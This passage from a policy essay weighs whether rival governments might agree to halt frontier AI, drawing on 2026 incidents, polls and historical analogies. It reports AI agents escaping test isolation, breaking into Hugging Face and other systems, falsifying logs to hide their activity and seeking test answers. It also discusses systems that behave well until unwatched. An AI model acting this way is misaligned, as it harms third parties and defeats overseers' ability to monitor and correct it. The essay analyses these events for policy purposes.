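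Talks of this kind are poor evidence for either reading, because a government would probably hold them in both cases. Suppose, as an invented example, that two rivals who will eventually accept restraint hold such talks 95 per cent of the time, and that rivals who never will hold them 70 per cent of the time. Someone who had put the chance of eventual restraint at 10 per cent should then raise it to

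(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.70) ≈ 13 per cent.

Actions that only a government willing to stop would take should count as much stronger evidence. Publishing a definition of a reportable incident would be a small action of this kind. Joint tests of a model before its release would be a larger one, as would a trial of monitoring equipment in one data centre on each side. A limit on either country's own training runs would be nearly conclusive evidence that the country was willing to stop.

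On the evidence to late November, the pessimists describe present policy more accurately. Nothing the American and Chinese governments have agreed to prevents them from racing as fast as they can, and the strongest measure either took that month was a restriction on the other. This doesn't show that they could never go further. The main obstacle is that the American government openly rejects the global institutions a wide regime would need, whereas nobody has yet tested China's professed support for human control with an offer that would require it to give something up.

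In the table, commitments are non-binding promises by a government or its companies, and binding acts are laws or regulations. The entries cover the acts most relevant to a halt.

| Government | Words | Commitments | Binding acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | AI is "almost completely good"; America must stay ahead; no global regulation, but "joint guardrails" with China | Bletchley Declaration; human control of nuclear weapons; dialogue and incident channel with China; voluntary accord with six companies; unwritten agreement on military AI, by Bessent's account | Chip controls against China; no federal limit on the capability of American models |
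| China | AI must stay under human control; no country should seek absolute advantage | Bletchley Declaration; human control of nuclear weapons; dialogue and incident channel with the United States | Rules on chatbots and on labelling AI content; no limit on capability |
| Russia | Nobody can stop AI; a race is dangerous, and so is a foreign monopoly | Talks with the United States and China on nuclear risks, not on AI | None that limits advanced AI |
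| Britain | Superintelligence is on the horizon; the world needs rules | Bletchley Declaration; government testing of models, largely by consent | No law specifically for the most powerful models |
| France | The world needs rules, and France needs an AI industry | Bletchley and Paris declarations | The EU's AI Act, which imposes duties on large models and allows their withdrawal from sale |

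## What could change a government's mind

None of the five permanent members has shown that it wants a halt, but governments have changed their minds about dangerous technologies before, often after an accident, a scientific discovery or a shift in public mood. In 2026, AI systems repeatedly broke into computers without authorisation, which was an early test of how accidents affect governments' views.

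### The breaches of 2026

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, with reduced safeguards, on computers it had tried to cut off from the internet. The models got around those controls and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own, took part and falsified logs to try to conceal their activity. Fortune (2026) reports that they were looking for answers to help them pass the test. A Hugging Face employee who studied the intrusion concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

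Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were escaping their test environments. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the behaviour had appeared in May, more than two months before the breach, and OpenAI judged it a failure of alignment as much as of security. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

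In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent was collecting public health data, not taking a hacking test. In June it entered three government websites and opened private files of general data about Medicare, the national health insurance programme, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The company noticed the breach in August and told the government in September, through a low-level public email inbox.

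Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the OpenAI breach minor, and it apparently broke no existing law. His government still accepted all 18 of a review's recommendations on 10 November. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* describes plans for compulsory reporting and a regulator that could test models and impose heavy penalties, with a bill due in 2027. A parliamentary committee had also asked for independent experts inside leading AI companies, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). None of these measures would stop anyone from training a more capable model. Defence Minister Richard Marles said Australia could not run away from AI.

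In Washington, alarm about AI came just before the midterm elections. On 15 September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). A day later, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the midterms was essentially gone. By the end of the month, the bipartisan talks had stalled, according to their *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

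The Democrats then won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists the bills that the new Congress may take up. The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican introduced in June, before either breach became public, would let the commerce secretary suspend the development of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Sanders-Casar bill would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to enter secured systems without authorisation, which OpenAI's agents have already shown.

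In early December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus on which ideas might become law. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of both houses. Even if every Democrat voted to override, about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate would have to join them. A treaty would also need two-thirds of the Senate, or 67 votes.

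Officials mostly responded to the breaches as they would to a data leak, proposing reporting duties, auditors and penalties. Such rules could still matter for an agreement. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, told VOA that the planned US-China incident channel would work only if each government first required its own companies to report serious incidents.

### What a more persuasive accident would need

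Governments could blame the 2026 breaches on human carelessness. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards and missed the warnings, so a minister could reasonably conclude that better security would have prevented the breaches. An accident would be more persuasive if a system acted against its developers' wishes even though they had taken proper care. The falsified logs are some evidence of such behavior, since weak isolation may explain how the agents got out but not why they hid what they did. However, the agents were still pursuing the task that OpenAI had set them.

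The harm would also have to be visible, because people would not be frightened by harm that appeared only in a few private files of health statistics. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, told VOA that the American and Chinese governments would probably focus on incidents with serious physical or economic effects, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

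Finally, the accident would have to hurt more than one power. If an American system damaged only the United States, Chinese officials could blame American recklessness, and if it damaged only China, they might suspect an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites researcher Christopher LaRoche's warning that it is unclear how either government would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

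The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986 had a clear cause, visible victims and fallout that crossed many borders. Within five months governments had adopted two conventions, one obliging them to warn one another of nuclear accidents and the other on emergency help. Italy closed its reactors after a referendum, but France went on building them, and Western governments could say that their own reactors had a safer design. After an AI disaster, a government whose companies had built a different model could also say that theirs was safer.

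### Why a shock may speed up the race

An accident that showed how dangerous AI had become would also show how powerful it was, which could lead governments to race rather than pause. The Soviet Sputnik satellite harmed nobody, but within a year of its launch in October 1957 the United States had founded NASA and the agency now called DARPA. Hiroshima frightened many scientists into supporting international control of the bomb, but it also made Stalin more determined to build one. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a shock that raised the estimated harm of losing control from 1 to 1.5 could lead a state that was willing to pause to race instead, if the shock also raised the winner's advantage from 0.7 to 1.

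American officials already reason this way. The Straits Times reports that Bessent sees an American lead as the defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. In September, two months after the Hugging Face breach, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to the newspaper's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

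A spying scandal that autumn allows a rough comparison. In October the press reported that American officials suspected a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive of working for Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry called the claim groundless. According to Lau and colleagues, the affair strengthened a bipartisan push for tighter chip export controls in the year-end defence bill. Members of Congress who feared China had a familiar measure and a bill to attach it to, while those who feared the technology were still debating what to propose.

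### What scientists can agree on

A scientific body could give rival governments the same account of the danger before any disaster. The International AI Safety Report, first published in January 2025 under Yoshua Bengio, brought together about a hundred experts. Thirty countries nominated advisers to it, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. The report made no policy recommendations, and it found that experts disagree widely on how likely a loss of control is. The UN has its own scientific panel of forty members. The United States, whose support a halt most needs, voted against appointing them, so the panel's findings may carry the least weight there.

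Because experts disagree, each government can choose which ones to rely on. Roussel and colleagues cite survey data from more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent of whom saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster such as permanent loss of human control. Officials can use these figures to argue either that a large part of the field sees a serious risk of catastrophe or that about half of it does not, depending on whether they are worried themselves.

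Even near-unanimity among scientists might not be enough to change what governments do. Scientists persuaded most governments that climate change was a real danger, but not that each government should pay to reduce it. The UN's climate panel published its first report in 1990, and governments signed a framework treaty two years later, but annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half.

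Roussel and colleagues are more hopeful. They connect the open letter of March 2023, in which more than 30,000 people called for a six-month pause, to President Biden's executive order on AI that October and the founding of government safety institutes. They infer that governments now see losing control of AI as a worse outcome than they used to, which brings a moratorium closer. But the laboratories did not adopt the pause, and Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Policy can therefore loosen even as public alarm grows.

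### Warnings from the people building it

Company leaders have an obvious reason to play down the dangers of their products, so their warnings should count for more than most. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in 2025 that there was a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", according to AP. His September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed with him.

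Officials have reasons to discount AI companies' warnings and calls for rules. Warning that a product may be powerful enough to end civilisation also helps sell it to investors, and strict rules may burden small competitors more than large ones. The companies are still developing more advanced models, and AP notes that nobody knows how much oversight they would accept. Amodei's proposals would also fit a slowdown much better than a halt.

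A leader can also believe the warning and decide to build the technology first. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, telling Roosevelt that a new kind of bomb might be possible and that Germany might be working on one. Roosevelt set up a committee that eventually led to the Manhattan Project. The Trump administration has kept trying to win the AI race even though Vice President Vance, according to Rodriguez and Cox, read *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, in which a race ends in extinction or permanent tyranny.

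### Voters

AP reports that 64 per cent of Americans in a September 2026 AP-NORC poll said AI was developing "too fast", but someone can think so and still oppose a ban. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the *Statement on Superintelligence*, had put a more relevant question to 2,000 American adults in 2025. Roussel and colleagues report that 64 per cent of them thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. The question included no drawbacks to waiting, and some people might answer differently if told that China would carry on. Because the two polls used different questions, the matching figures don't show that opinion stayed the same.

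Opinion varies in other countries. In a January 2025 YouGov poll commissioned by the campaign group ControlAI, 60 per cent of 2,344 British adults favoured a ban on AI smarter than humans. In a 2024 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. The Chinese sample was more urban and educated than China's population, and people who like AI products may still fear superintelligence. Still, Xi cannot be voted out, and he probably faces much less popular pressure to stop than an American president does.

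American voters have begun to act on their dislike of AI. In one exit poll, 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. Voters also approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, though many of them were probably thinking of electricity bills. Such opposition could slow the building of data centres even if nobody fears human extinction, but companies could build in other states or abroad instead.

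A new American group called Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier AI development and has modelled its campaign on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, AP reports. About a million people marched in New York for disarmament in June 1982, and the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution the next year. Reagan rejected the idea and won 49 of 50 states in 1984. The movement never got its freeze, but it may have had a delayed effect, since Reagan softened his language towards Moscow that year and signed the INF Treaty three years later.

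### Jobs

Job losses from AI could affect far more voters than any laboratory accident. They would give politicians in every country a reason to act, even those who think superintelligence is a fantasy.

A government can respond to unemployment without slowing AI. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a fund for retraining and tuition, financed by revenue linked to AI data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. The more such programmes depend on AI revenue, the more their beneficiaries stand to lose from a halt. Governments have also protected new machinery against workers' opposition. When English textile workers smashed new equipment in 1811 and 1812, Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death. China, whose working-age population is shrinking, may welcome some of the automation that American workers fear.

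### Leaders who fear for their own power

Kokotajlo thinks superintelligence should worry politicians in a way nuclear weapons never did. He told Rodriguez and Cox that a president can't use a nuclear arsenal to become dictator because it is little use in a domestic struggle. Superintelligence, however, would help its owner win elections, manage the police and outwit rivals. Anyone in American politics who doesn't expect to control it therefore has a selfish reason to want a deal.

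Leaders' desire to keep their authority is a promising motive because it doesn't require them to care about humanity. In China, the Communist Party has shown that it will sacrifice commercial gains to keep its authority. In November 2020, financial regulators stopped Ant Group from completing what would have been the world's largest share sale, days after the billionaire Jack Ma, whose company it was, criticised them in public.

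The same example shows the limit of the motive, because Beijing wanted control over its technology companies and later encouraged them to grow again. A leader who expected to command superintelligence personally might want it for use against opponents. The fear would most strongly motivate legislators, generals and party rivals, who usually have less say over AI policy than the leader. It becomes a strong argument for a halt only if the leader doubts that anyone, including the leader, could control the system.

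A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project announcement suggested that a frightened American government would take over the AI companies. A takeover would be simple to explain to voters and has legal precedents. It would make a later halt easier to enforce at home, but it could also turn several commercial projects into a single national one, which Beijing would find more threatening.

### How Plan A imagines the agreement

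The scenario in *Introducing Plan A* combines several of these causes. A series of shocks in the late 2020s, called "Mythos moments" after an Anthropic model, convinces American officials that they have no control over events while the race lasts. Analysts still warn that China would gain a dangerous advantage if the United States slowed down alone, so the president proposes joint rules. China accepts because it has similar fears and is losing the race. The paper assumes wise American leadership and concentrates on making the Chinese response believable.

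Rodriguez and Cox place the president's choice in 2028 or 2029. Kokotajlo told them he now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress relies heavily on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's. If he is right, regulating first is less dangerous than supporters of racing believe. But Washington would be relying on China being unable to keep advancing by itself.

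Kokotajlo compares the cooperation he has in mind to that between American and Soviet officials in the Second World War, who constantly coordinated their plans even as Soviet spies were stealing Manhattan Project secrets. This is a good example of governments working together despite distrust, but the two countries became allies only after Germany had invaded the Soviet Union and declared war on the United States, and no danger from AI is yet as obvious.

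The authors don't expect their plan to happen. Rodriguez and Cox report that they give it, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance. Friedman cites a range of 3 to 15 per cent for individual authors, along with the project's estimate that such an agreement would have a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years. Multiplying the lowest and highest of these figures by the 52 per cent chance of survival gives

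0.03 × 0.52 ≈ 2 per cent

0.20 × 0.52 ≈ 10 per cent

as the range for an agreement that both begins and lasts ten years in good condition.

Friedman objects that a scenario meant to test a policy can't assume the political change the policy depends on. A Semafor columnist compares the plan to a fairy tale in which leaders set aside politics, personal interest and greed. *Introducing Plan A* defends the plan as preparation for a crisis, citing the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in crises and depends on which plans are available at the time. This is a good reason to write the plan, but it doesn't make the crisis, or the right response to it, any more likely.

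Outside forecasters are no more optimistic. In November 2026 Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of September's summit may be close to the most the US-China relationship allows, according to VOA. He believes the American lead is small enough for China to hope to catch up, which complicates any talks. Neither gave a probability or an end date, so both could be right about the next two years without contradicting Plan A.

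### The case that fear will fade

Everything so far assumes that the danger will become more obvious. Governments may instead find that AI is controllable, or that it changes the world more slowly than its developers expect. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank CFG, describes five scenarios for which policymakers should prepare, ranging from a new "AI winter" of disappointing progress to an intelligence explosion.

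The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case most fully in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to be as transformative as electricity, but they expect the change to take decades. A new method becomes useful only after companies have built products on it, and those products spread only as fast as people reorganise their work. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electric power, because owners first had to redesign the buildings around it. In medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous, caution and regulation slow adoption further.

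Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute the idea that a more intelligent system must escape control. They argue that a system's effect on the world depends on the power people give it as well as on its abilities. Operators can restrict its access, monitor it, require human approval for risky steps and build in automatic cut-offs, as they already do with other complex machinery. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means preparing society to withstand accidents and misuse. They think drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, partly by concentrating it in a few hands.

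Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, doubts that today's systems are on the path to human-level intelligence. He argues that large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, do not understand the physical world and cannot plan properly. He expects researchers to eventually build human-level machines by other methods and to design them to pursue goals within built-in limits. On this view, a halt now would restrict the wrong technology.

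Fear has faded in this way before. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause on certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and a year later they met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions. The first American rules were strict, but no disaster followed, and officials relaxed them within a few years. By 1982 patients with diabetes could use insulin made by genetically altered bacteria. If AI cured diseases and its accidents remained small, voters might see a halt as a threat to their own treatment.

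The breaches of 2026 don't settle the matter. Narayanan and Kapoor's methods include the kind of isolation and monitoring that failed at OpenAI, but the company had reduced some safeguards and overlooked warnings, so the breaches weren't a fair test of those methods. LeCun's position looks like a weaker reason for calm. Kokotajlo points out that researchers have overcome each supposed barrier to this kind of AI within a couple of years, and systems can break into networks without understanding the physical world as people do. The sceptics have a stronger case about the wider economy, which may change slowly even if laboratories advance fast. Governments would then see the benefits for years while the main danger stayed inside a few companies.

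Sceptics of AI risk can affect policy even if they are wrong, because an American or Chinese leader who wants to continue developing AI can always find a distinguished scientist who thinks it is safe. For the same reason, a leading sceptic's change of mind might influence governments more than another warning from someone who was already worried.

### Evidence that comes too late

An actual loss of control over an AI system would be the most convincing evidence that one can happen. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that some failures may become obvious only when nobody can correct them, because an intelligent system with the wrong goals might behave well until it no longer had to. If so, a period without incidents would reassure governments without showing that they were safe. Sceptics can fairly object that this makes the theory hard to disprove.

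Governments are also slow. OpenAI noticed the Australian breach about two months after it happened, disclosed it a month later, and may face a new law in 2027. Treaties take longer. The talks that led to the INF Treaty ran from 1981 to 1987, with a long interruption. By comparison, Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028.

A simple calculation shows what this delay could cost. Suppose superintelligence is N years away, a convincing accident happens once every M years on average, and governments need T years after it to agree on a halt and enforce it. If accidents come at random, the chance that one comes early enough is

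1 − e^(−(N − T)/M).

With N = 4, M = 4 and T = 3, the chance is about 22 per cent. If governments had already drafted the terms and built the monitoring equipment, so that T fell to 1, it would be about 53 per cent. If superintelligence were 20 years away, it would be about 99 per cent even with T = 3, so people who expect slow progress have much less reason to worry about waiting for proof. Accidents may also become more frequent as systems become more capable, which would raise the chance. However, the formula assumes that leaders respond to accidents with restraint, and they might race instead.

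Governments could act sooner if they decided in advance what evidence would make them stop. The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act is a domestic version of this, since the commerce secretary could act without waiting for Congress. Washington and Beijing could agree that both would suspend large training runs if either detected a specified failure, such as a model copying itself outside its developer's control. Leaders who doubt the danger might sign because they would expect never to have to act. But each government would have to admit the failure when it happened, and the agreement would not lead to a suspension if the system hid its failures.
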